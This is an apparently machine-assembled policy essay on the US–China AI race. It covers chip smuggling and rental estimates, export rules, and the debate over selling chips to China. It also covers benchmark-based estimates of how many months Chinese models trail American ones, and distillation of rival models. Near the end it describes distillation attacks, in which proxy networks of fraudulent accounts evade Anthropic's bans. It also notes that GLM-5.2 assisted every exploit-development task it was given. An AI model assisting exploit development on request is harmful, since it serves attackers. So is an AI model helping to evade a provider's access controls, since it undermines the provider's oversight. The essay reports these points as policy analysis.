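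In one simulation, the median estimate was that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, but the true number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The simulation repeatedly drew values for each unknown, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, from ranges based on reported cases where possible. At the median, smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity that China acquired that year (range 1% to 40%) and 6% of the inference capacity (range 1% to 30%). These are shares of one year's additions, so they don't show how much of China's total compute was smuggled.

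Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the estimate to the end of 2025 using two methods. The first starts with publicly alleged cases of diversion, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts these for false allegations and failed deliveries, then scales them up, assuming that about a quarter of the trade is detected, to get 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by their yearly sales and gives 700,000. Combining the two produces the median of 660,000 that Epoch AI uses for China's total compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 480,000 of the 660,000 arrived in 2025, three times as many as in 2024.

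The two calculations support each other less than they seem to. Both use some of the same press reports, and the figures for dealers come largely from Grunewald and Fist. The assumption that a quarter of the trade is discovered also matters a lot. Epoch AI chose it partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10% to 80% possible.

Two cases account for about nine tenths of the alleged diversions. In the larger one, the US Justice Department has charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending them on to China. The indictment traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, though prosecutors allege that most of what the front company ordered went there. In the other case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could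 find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown in court where the other 50,000 went. If they never reached China, the total for known cases would fall by more than a third.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, claimed there was "no evidence" of chip diversion, according to a campaign page of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. He resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported.

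### What enforcement has achieved

The best evidence that enforcement can work comes from Malaysia, which began to require permits for exporting AI chips when Washington threatened to restrict shipments to the country. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. This shows that a transit country can disrupt a route quickly, but China may have lost less than 80% of its smuggled chips, because smugglers could have moved to other countries or stopped declaring their cargo as servers. Chinese companies could also rent the same chips without moving them out of Malaysia.

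Investigations have been slower. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 but asked Nvidia for records only in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, after large shipments had gone out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, has few people to do this work. City Journal counted 12 export control officers worldwide in 2025, one of them responsible for all of Southeast Asia. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers had earned about $140 million from three reported cases, more than double the bureau's yearly enforcement budget of $55 million.

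More staff would help only if inspectors knew where to look. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* finds that evasion is probably more common than officials suspect, since smugglers combine several tactics in one shipment. It recommends certified distributors and approved shipping companies, so that a chip has a traceable history from its first sale. Grunewald and Fist would add software that lets the owner prove a chip is not in China. Inspectors could then detect a missing chip without visiting the data centre, and the Trump administration has told officials to explore the idea in its AI plan.

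Congress has several bills on the subject. In August 2026 Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced a package of four, one of which would require a yearly public assessment of China's chips, data centres and attempts to evade controls, as Prokerala's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) reported. Estimates of smuggling differ fivefold between their low and high ends, so better information would be worth having even if it stopped no shipments. Other Senate proposals would track chips and align controls more closely with those of American allies.

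### Renting chips abroad

80,000 Hours describes how four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. Sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, so each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives. They planned to train the model in Malaysia and fly home with it. Larger companies have longer-term arrangements. Tencent rents top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented compute is in Malaysia and Singapore.

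The export rules did not cover renting chips because the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that a provider of computing capacity was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that the bureau had held this view for nearly twenty years.

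The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit power over such rentals, but the Senate still had not passed it in November. A milder bill from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspicious customers voluntarily, as *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) explains. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reported that Nvidia had told its customers it would no longer sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, though a data centre could still rent 49% of its chips to them under that rule.

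The Trump administration then acted without waiting for the Senate. Its November rule requires suppliers of advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than a set amount of compute to Chinese companies. The rule applies worldwide and extends to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It also covers chips already installed if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese customers. Data centres already providing this much compute have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

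The limit is low, at 12 million units of total processing performance (the export rules' measure of computing power), or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The engineers with the suitcases would have exceeded it several times over if each of their 300 servers held the usual eight chips of that class. To stop companies from splitting one large rental among several buildings, the rule adds up the compute of data centres that share work over a network.

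Data centres have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and chip suppliers must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The licence requirement also applies when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Without this rule, a Chinese developer could avoid the requirement by hiring a foreign company to do the training.

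The rule leaves some gaps. Chinese companies can still rent smaller numbers of chips in unlinked data centres, which would be little use for training a frontier model but could run models for users. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, and inspectors may find it hard to tell whether a rented chip is being used for one. BIS can also grant licences, so the rule's effect depends on how many it approves.

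A court might also strike down the rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the bureau thought it needed a new law to regulate rentals. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. The Senate could settle the legal question by passing the bill.

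The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. This part relies on ordinary export-control powers and should make smuggling harder even if the limits on renting fail.

### Legal sales and graphics cards

The US government has repeatedly changed which AI chips it allows companies to sell to China. It restricted the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction that summer. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Late in 2025, Trump refused to allow sales of the B30A but agreed to allow sales of the H200, which the government approved in January 2026. The H200 has almost six times the H20's computing power. Chinese developers could use it to build training clusters as powerful as American ones at about 50% higher cost, according to the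 Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

The number of chips matters more than the approval itself. Carnegie Endowment (2025) distinguishes between selling a few hundred thousand chips of this class and selling several million. It cites an Institute for Progress estimate that China would buy over two million in a year if nothing stopped it. An H200 has the same computing power as an H100, so two million would have added about 70% to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's count.

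American policy allowed a large transfer of compute to China, but Beijing prevented it, at least for a time, by telling Chinese AI companies to hold off buying the chips. The US permission still stands, so Beijing could reverse its decision whenever its companies need the chips badly enough. The US would have to change its own rules to prevent the sales.

Chinese companies turned instead to graphics cards, which are normally used for games and design and fall just under the export limits. 80,000 Hours reports that the companies bought more than a million Nvidia cards in 2026 for AI work. For densely built chips, the limit is 1,600 units of processing performance, while an H100 has about 15,800, so a million cards at that limit would equal only about 100,000 H100s. Less dense designs can be more powerful before they need a licence, so the real figure may be higher, but graphics cards are probably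 still the smallest of the four channels.

### Will American chips supply two-thirds of China's compute?

80,000 Hours says that about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute will come from American chips by the end of 2027. By ChinaTalk's count, American chips already supply 68%, including rented chips and assuming that all legal imports are American. Without rented chips, the share is 50%.

Whether the share stays at two-thirds depends mainly on how much compute Chinese companies rent. The table projects ChinaTalk's count forward on simple assumptions: Huawei makes 880,000 H100-equivalents in both 2026 and 2027 (Epoch AI's estimate for 2026), smugglers bring in 480,000 a year, as in 2025, and China buys no H200s. In one case, Chinese companies keep renting 5% of the world's AI compute, as they do now, while Nvidia adds 23 million H100-equivalents a year. In the other, the new rule ends all renting.

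| Millions of H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk's count | End of 2027, renting keeps pace | End of 2027, no renting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 0.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Imported legally | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Smuggled | 0.45 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 | 3.4 | 0 |
| American share | 68% | 66% | 41% |

The claim is reasonable if Chinese companies can keep renting. If the November rule works, the American share could fall to about 40%, although two million H200s would bring it back to nearly 60%. The projection leaves out graphics cards, which would raise the American share slightly, and chips from Huawei's Chinese competitors, which would lower it. Huawei may also make fewer chips in 2027 once its foreign memory runs out.

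Total compute matters more than the share. China would have 7.9 million H100-equivalents if its developers could rent chips and 4.5 million if they couldn't, so ending rentals would reduce their compute by over 40%. No realistic crackdown on smuggling would reduce it by as much.

### What forecasters expected for 2026

The forecast of 31 to 1 for compute added in 2026 comes from the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which appeared in October and also covers other policies. It measured output in equivalents of Nvidia's B300 and expected 6.89 million from American chip designers and 167,000 from Chinese ones. It assumed that the United States would get 75% of the American chips not going to China, and its partners the rest. With no exports and no smuggling, the American advantage is

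6.89 × 0.75 ÷ 0.167 ≈ 31.

If smugglers take 4% of American output, or 276,000 chips, and manufacturers cannot make more to replace them, the advantage falls to

(6.89 − 0.276) × 0.75 ÷ (0.167 + 0.276) ≈ 11.

The smuggled chips barely reduce the American total but more than double the small Chinese one. The December report repeated the analysis for the H200.

| Policy in 2026 | Compute added, US to China |
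|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 to 1 |
| No exports, 4% smuggled | 11.2 or 11.7 to 1 |
| B30A sales, China takes 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 3.3 to 4.0 to 1 |
| B30A sales, China takes 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.7 to 2.4 to 1 |
| Sales by all American chip designers | 1.6 to 1, or a 1.1 to 1 Chinese advantage |
| Unrestricted H200 sales | 6.7 to about 1.2 to 1 |

The ranges for the B30A depend on whether manufacturers can expand production to meet Chinese demand. The range for the H200 is wider because it also depends on whether American developers use 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia's newest chips support but the H200 does not.

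With the B30A refused and the H200 approved but unsold, 2026 has looked most like the scenario with 4% smuggled. That is Grunewald and Fist's estimate for 2024, and it fits 2025 fairly well. Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 H100-equivalents smuggled is about 3.5% of what American designers produced in 2025. The 4% figure may be too high for 2026, because investigators have disrupted several large smuggling operations.

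Even so, 11 to 1 probably overstates the US advantage in added compute, because the scenario leaves out renting. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the Institute for Progress counts them as compute for America's partners. If Chinese companies rented 5% of the new American chips as well, the advantage would be about 6 to 1.

### Should the United States sell chips to China?

Supporters of selling chips to China make three arguments. The first is that Nvidia would earn money it could spend on better chips. China accounted for 26% of its revenue before the 2022 export controls. The second, which Huang has made most prominently, is that Chinese developers would keep writing their software for American chips and so stay dependent on them. The third is that Huawei would lose customers, and with them the income and experience it needs to catch up. David Sacks also pushed to loosen restrictions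 on Nvidia's sales abroad while he was Trump's AI adviser.

The Institute for Progress answers that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand in China, so American chips would add to China's total without replacing Huawei's. It also expects Beijing to reserve part of the market for Chinese chips whatever Washington does, and Beijing's instruction on the H200 has since supported this prediction. American companies are also short of chips. Amazon says it won't be able to meet its customers' demand for compute in 2026 or 2027, so Nvidia can sell at home the chips it doesn't sell to China.

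The argument about Huawei may become stronger with time. Huawei can now sell everything it makes, but if Chinese factories can make more chips than Chinese companies want by 2028, as Bernstein forecasts, an American chip sold in China would take a customer from Huawei. China's dependence on American chips also gives the United States limited leverage, because chips China has already bought keep working after sales stop. Renting chips to China would give the United States more control, since it could cut off access at any time.

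Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accuses some supporters of sales, including Sacks, of inconsistency. They oppose AI safety laws because these might make the United States lose its lead over China, yet they want to sell China the chips on which the lead depends. He estimates that the safety laws under discussion in 2025 would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model, so a developer that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large. Large sales of the B30A would have reduced the lead far more, cutting the American advantage in new compute from about 30 to 1 to 1.7 to 1.

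Supporters of chip sales can reply that they are protecting the lead over a longer period. A safety law burdens American developers without weakening China, whereas chip sales might weaken Huawei for years, so it would be consistent to support sales and oppose safety laws. Alexander doubts that sales would weaken Huawei, since China has a long record of buying foreign technology and then building its own version. He also rejects the argument that a smaller American lead would keep China from panicking and working even harder on its own chips. He points out that someone who wants a small lead for that reason can't also oppose safety laws for making the lead smaller.

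AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise that avoids much of his criticism. The United States would sell only chips no better than those China already makes in large numbers, and would limit how many it sells based on the two countries' relative compute. American companies could then compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers each new Nvidia design. The H200 would not qualify, since Huawei doesn't plan to match it before the end of 2027.

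Alexander's comparison works best against people who oppose modest safety laws. Pacing would cost much more than 1% or 2% of a training run, and he accepts that concern about China could justify opposing rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially. Someone can therefore consistently reject pacing because of China, but it is hard to do so while supporting large chip sales. Those sales would also use up the lead, without giving American developers extra time for safety.

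## How many months behind are Chinese models?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. American developers tend to delay releasing their strongest models, which may hide another month or two of the gap, so four to nine months is a reasonable range.

Each of these figures is the time since an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. Chinese developers could take more or less time than that to reach today's American level.

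### Turning test scores into months

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Epoch AI gives these scores for some of the American models that came before it:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
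| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 |

To find the gap on a given day, Epoch AI takes the score of the best Chinese model and looks for the last day on which the best American model was no better. It treats models within one point of each other as equal. GPT-5 was no better than Kimi K2.6, and Gemini 3 Pro was the first American model to beat it by more than a point. The last day without a better American model was therefore 17 November 2025, which puts Kimi K2.6 five months behind when it came out. The gap then grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears.

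A cruder calculation gives the same answer. The best American score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the six-point gap between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro equals about five months of progress.

A different matching rule would change the result considerably. Kimi K2.6's score is slightly closer to GPT-5's than to Gemini 3 Pro's, and GPT-5 was already more than eight months old when K2.6 came out. Matching each Chinese model with the American model whose score is closest would therefore give a lag of eight months instead of five. American records come in jumps, so when a Chinese score falls between two of them, the estimated lag can vary by the time between those two records.

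The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The gap would be more than eight months at the bottom of that range, while at the top Kimi K2.6 would have been ahead of every American model in the table. The gap is probably less uncertain than this range implies, because the intervals for American models also extend further above the scores than below them, which suggests that much of the error is common to all the scores.

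### The main estimates

Epoch AI calculated the gap between Chinese and American models for each day from 2023 to December 2025. For 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the same index to compare open-weight models from any country with closed ones instead. The two comparisons overlap, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

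Two government bodies run their own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates Chinese models as part of Trump's AI plan. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

Some estimates are less formal. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives his judgement of the model that Moonshot released in July. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) reports figures from Epoch AI and Mozilla.

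| Source and date | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models, general ability | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Edwards and Emberson, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, general ability | 4 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, general ability | 6 |
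| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Mowshowitz, July 2026 | Kimi K3, overall judgement | At least 4, probably 6 |
| Mozilla, September 2026, reported by Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2026, reported by Tom's Hardware | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |
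| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | Best Chinese and best American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 |

Chinese models are probably further behind than the four months estimated for open-weight models. Edwards and Emberson put the average difference in score at eight points, which is about seven months of American progress at 14 points a year. They compare it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Epoch AI's day-by-day rule would also give more than four months. By that rule, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was nearly six months behind when it came out in January, and its successor, Kimi K2.6, was five months behind in April. Epoch AI probably used a more generous rule to match open and closed models for its four-month estimate.

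### How CAISI tests Chinese models

CAISI (2026) treats models like students in an exam. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task from the pattern of right and wrong answers. With θ for ability and δ for difficulty,

chance of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

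DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included two that developers could not easily have trained for. One is PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language. The other is the unpublished part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved on some of CAISI's tests.

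| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 90% | 100% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 87% | 96% |
| Fixing software, public (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 73% | 81% |
| Rewriting software, private (PortBench) | 44% | 41% | 78% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | No result | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 32% | 71% |

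V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on the public software test and by 34 on the private one. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same scores as V4 Pro on both tests, so the larger gap on the private test does not by itself show that DeepSeek trained its model for the public one. The private test may be harder and so separate strong models from weaker ones better. Either way, a comparison that relies on the easier public tests understates the gap.

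CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026 and performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, about six months earlier. In cyber it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, about four months earlier. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored well below even Opus 4.6.

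AISI reached the same result for GLM-5.2 in cyber. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, the model scored closest to Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, on 70 tests of narrow hacking skills. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack.

### Kimi K3 and the models released since September

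Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 and beat the best American models in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described this as the end of a lead that earlier estimates had put at six to 12 months. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that by mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

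*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the two government institutes, also found a clear American lead in hacking. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, the best American models reached step 28.5 on average, Kimi K3 step 17, and GLM-5.2 step 11. A second test used 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's code. The best American models achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes, for 20 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 achieved it for none. The institutes did not convert these results into months.

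As of late November, Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, at 47. Tom's Hardware notes that a recent change to Artificial Analysis's tests had set Chinese models back slightly. To convert the 18-point gap into months, we would need to know when an American model would first have scored 47 on the new version.

The article also projects that the gap might widen to nine months if American companies make their models harder to copy and Chinese developers lose access to rented chips. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips, but the American rule on renting chips had been in force for only eight days when the article appeared, so it can hardly have affected the models in these rankings.

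### Errors in both directions

Release dates make the American lead look too small. ChinaTalk's article on an American slowdown puts the measured gap at six to seven months, but notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The author personally estimates that this adds two months to the American lead, for a total of eight to nine months. The correction is the difference between the two waits, so if American companies wait three months and Chinese companies wait one, it is two months. Nobody outside the companies can measure these waits well, so the estimate could easily be off by a month or more.

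Correcting for unreleased models matters more for some dangers than for others. A company that uses its best model to build the next one benefits from it before release, so any estimate of who is ahead in recursive self-improvement should include unreleased models. For harm the public might do with a model, the release date is the right date to use.

The gap also looks smaller when developers choose their own tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 beats Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests for which Moonshot published results, and beats Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. Mowshowitz suspects that Kimi K3 does better on tests than in practical use. Tests that are too easy can also hide a large difference in ability, as when every leading model solves more than 95% of the problems on a mathematics test.

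The measured gap also depends on when a model is tested. Institutes usually evaluate a Chinese model soon after its release, when it is closest to the frontier. Epoch AI's seven-month average also includes the days just before each Chinese release, when the gap is widest. A gap of six months at release could therefore correspond to an average gap of seven months or more.

Other errors make the gap look too large. Outside testers may understate a Chinese model's abilities. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics without a special prompt from Z.ai, the scores were 5% to 10% lower. CAISI used the prompt in its published results, but other testers may not. The network attack also had a limit of 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mowshowitz observes that Kimi K3 typically uses many more tokens than its American rivals, so the limit may have held it back more.

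The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI, as an American agency, probably has a political agenda. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind is among the longest of the 2026 estimates. But its later figure for GLM-5.2 in cyber agrees with AISI's, and it checked that it was running the Chinese models properly by reproducing some of their developers' own results.

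### Is the gap smaller in coding?

An average across many skills can hide a small gap in an important one. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese developers are closest to the Americans in agentic coding, where a model writes, runs and corrects software on its own. A small gap there would be worrying because AI research is largely software work and hacking relies on similar skills.

The evidence is mixed. Kimi K3's success in front-end coding supports ChinaTalk, as does GLM-5.2's four-month gap in cyber, compared with six months overall. But the Chinese models did badly on PortBench, which is also a coding test. GLM-5.2 solved 42%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5 and 80% for Mythos Preview, a more powerful Anthropic model. Chinese models seem to be close behind on common programming tasks and further behind on long or unfamiliar ones. The same goes for hacking, where Kimi K3 could complete many steps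 of an attack but not the most difficult exploits.

For members of the public who want to misuse a model, the gap in cyber ability is smaller than these tests suggest. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary users face those safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit-development tasks CAISI gave it, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

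### Has the gap shrunk since 2023?

The gap in months is smaller than at its peak in 2024, but it has not shrunk steadily. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024, 14 months later. The gap then fell to as little as four months. By December 2025 it had risen to about eight, because no Chinese model had yet surpassed o3, released that April. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the strongest Chinese releases that autumn, was only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model.

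Measurements from 2026 differ on whether the gap is growing. AISI found that the gap in cyber narrowed to 4–7 months, from 6–10 through most of 2025. Epoch AI found that the lag of open-weight models grew slightly, from three months in its October 2025 analysis to four. CAISI's chart for DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a widening gap, while Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant one, according to The Decoder. Two months later, CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 was two months shorter than its estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

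Some reports that China is catching up give the gap as a percentage instead of in months. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one and called this near parity. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Such percentages are a poor guide to the gap in months. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6 was less than 4% behind GPT-5.4 Pro, which amounted to a gap of five months.

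AI models also improve more in a month than they used to. When the first Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024, Chinese models were 14 months behind, but the best American models led by at most about four points on Epoch AI's index. When Kimi K2.6 came out two years later, it was only five months behind but trailed by six points. Chinese developers have therefore cut the delay by more than half without getting any closer in ability. Mowshowitz likewise writes that the gap with Kimi K3 is shorter in months, but that each month now brings more progress.

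### What four to nine months means for a two-year plan

In Amodei's example, a quarter of the lead goes to safety. A quarter of a four-to-nine-month lead is only one to two months, which a company could use to test one model more thoroughly before release. If the United States spent the full six months from his example on safety and Chinese developers kept their pace, it would be between three months ahead and two months behind.

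The measurements are also too imprecise to support a plan that uses up most of the lead. Two reasonable ways of matching Kimi K2.6 to an American model give gaps that differ by three months, which is as large as the lead the United States would have left in the best of these cases. A government would learn about a strong Chinese model only when the developer released it, and a single release can shorten the gap by several months. The government would therefore have to keep a few months in reserve to be confident of staying ahead.

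Every 2026 measurement of the lead is under 12 months, the lower end of Anthropic's target. The United States would have to extend its lead by 15 to 20 months before it could follow a plan that assumes a two-year lead.

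## Why is the model gap smaller than the compute gap?

A rival with a sixteenth of the leader's compute might be only about a year behind, because developers add compute and improve their methods so quickly. The best Chinese models are even closer, at four to nine months behind. Copying, better engineering and errors in the compute ratio could each explain the difference, and the sources disagree about how much each contributes.

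### Turning a compute ratio into months

Developers improve their models by using more chips and finding better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* combines the two into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over an earlier method. A developer that triples its compute and makes its methods four times as efficient has twelve times as much effective compute.

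Suppose the effective compute of both countries' developers grows by a factor of g each year, and the follower always has 1/R as much as the leader. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown R-fold, so

months of lead = 12 × ln(R) ÷ ln(g).

If g were 4 and R were 16, the lead would be two years, because the follower would have to grow fourfold twice.

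The Institute for Progress estimates that its 16 to 1 ratio between leading developers should by itself put the Americans about 13 months ahead, according to ChinaTalk. Working backwards through the formula, those two figures imply that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. The institute based its estimate on how capabilities have historically scaled with compute, and it seems to have used something close to the formula. 80,000 Hours reports the institute's finding that distillation closes about half the gap, and compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This matches the formula, in which halving the lead in months reduces the ratio to its square root, in this case from 16 to 4.

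Growth of thirteenfold a year is also plausible. If the cost of training a given model falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, spending on training would have to grow a little over threefold a year to reach that rate.

The table applies the same growth factor to other published ratios. The last column subtracts 6.5 months, the institute's estimate of the time Chinese developers recover through distillation.

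| US to China | Whose compute | Lead without copying | Lead after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | Leading developers (IFP) | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 9 to 1 | The two countries (Parrack) | 10.3 months | 3.8 months |
| 6 to 1 | China against the rest of the world (ChinaTalk) | 8.4 months | 1.9 months |
| 3.5 to 1 | One leading developer in each country (Parrack) | 5.9 months | Chinese models slightly ahead |

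A compute ratio of 3.5 to 1 would explain the measured gap without any copying, but at 16 to 1, something else must explain why about half of the expected lead is missing. At this growth rate, Parrack's ratio and the institute's estimate of distillation can't both be right unless another handicap, such as the poor software for Huawei's chips, holds Chinese developers back.

The growth factor matters as much as the ratio. Astral Codex Ten's rule of thumb, that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, implies growth of between 3.2-fold and tenfold a year. At 3.2-fold, even a 3.5 to 1 ratio would give a 13-month lead, and copying or efficiency would again have to close about half of it. The measured gap depends on the ratio, the growth factor and the benefit of copying, so that single number cannot determine all three.

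The formula requires the ratio of compute used to make better models, which none of these ratios measures exactly. American developers have far more customers to serve. If they spent half their compute on serving them while Chinese developers spent a quarter, a 16 to 1 lead in total compute would be about 11 to 1 in research and training, worth 11 months. A developer short of chips can also concentrate them on one important model. RAND argues that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more easily than a single training run, which helps explain how a country with few chips can still produce a few strong models.

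If the institute's ratio is right, stopping distillation could roughly double the American lead without any change in the chip supply. If 3.5 to 1 is the better figure, stopping it would add much less, and the lead would depend mostly on chips.

### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts, records the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The method dates back at least to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, which Toner (2026) cites in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The developer can choose prompts that target the skills it wants to transfer (CNAS, 2026).

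Much distillation is authorised. Companies make small, cheap versions of their own models this way, and OpenAI offers customers tools for it. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of that competitor's terms. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a Chinese developer has to hide its identity to distil Claude.

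Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how Chinese developers distill Claude through proxy services. These services resell access to Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts, and open new accounts when Anthropic bans old ones. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests from Chinese developers with those of ordinary customers. A single prompt usually looks harmless, so Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, spread over hundreds of accounts and aimed at one narrow skill.

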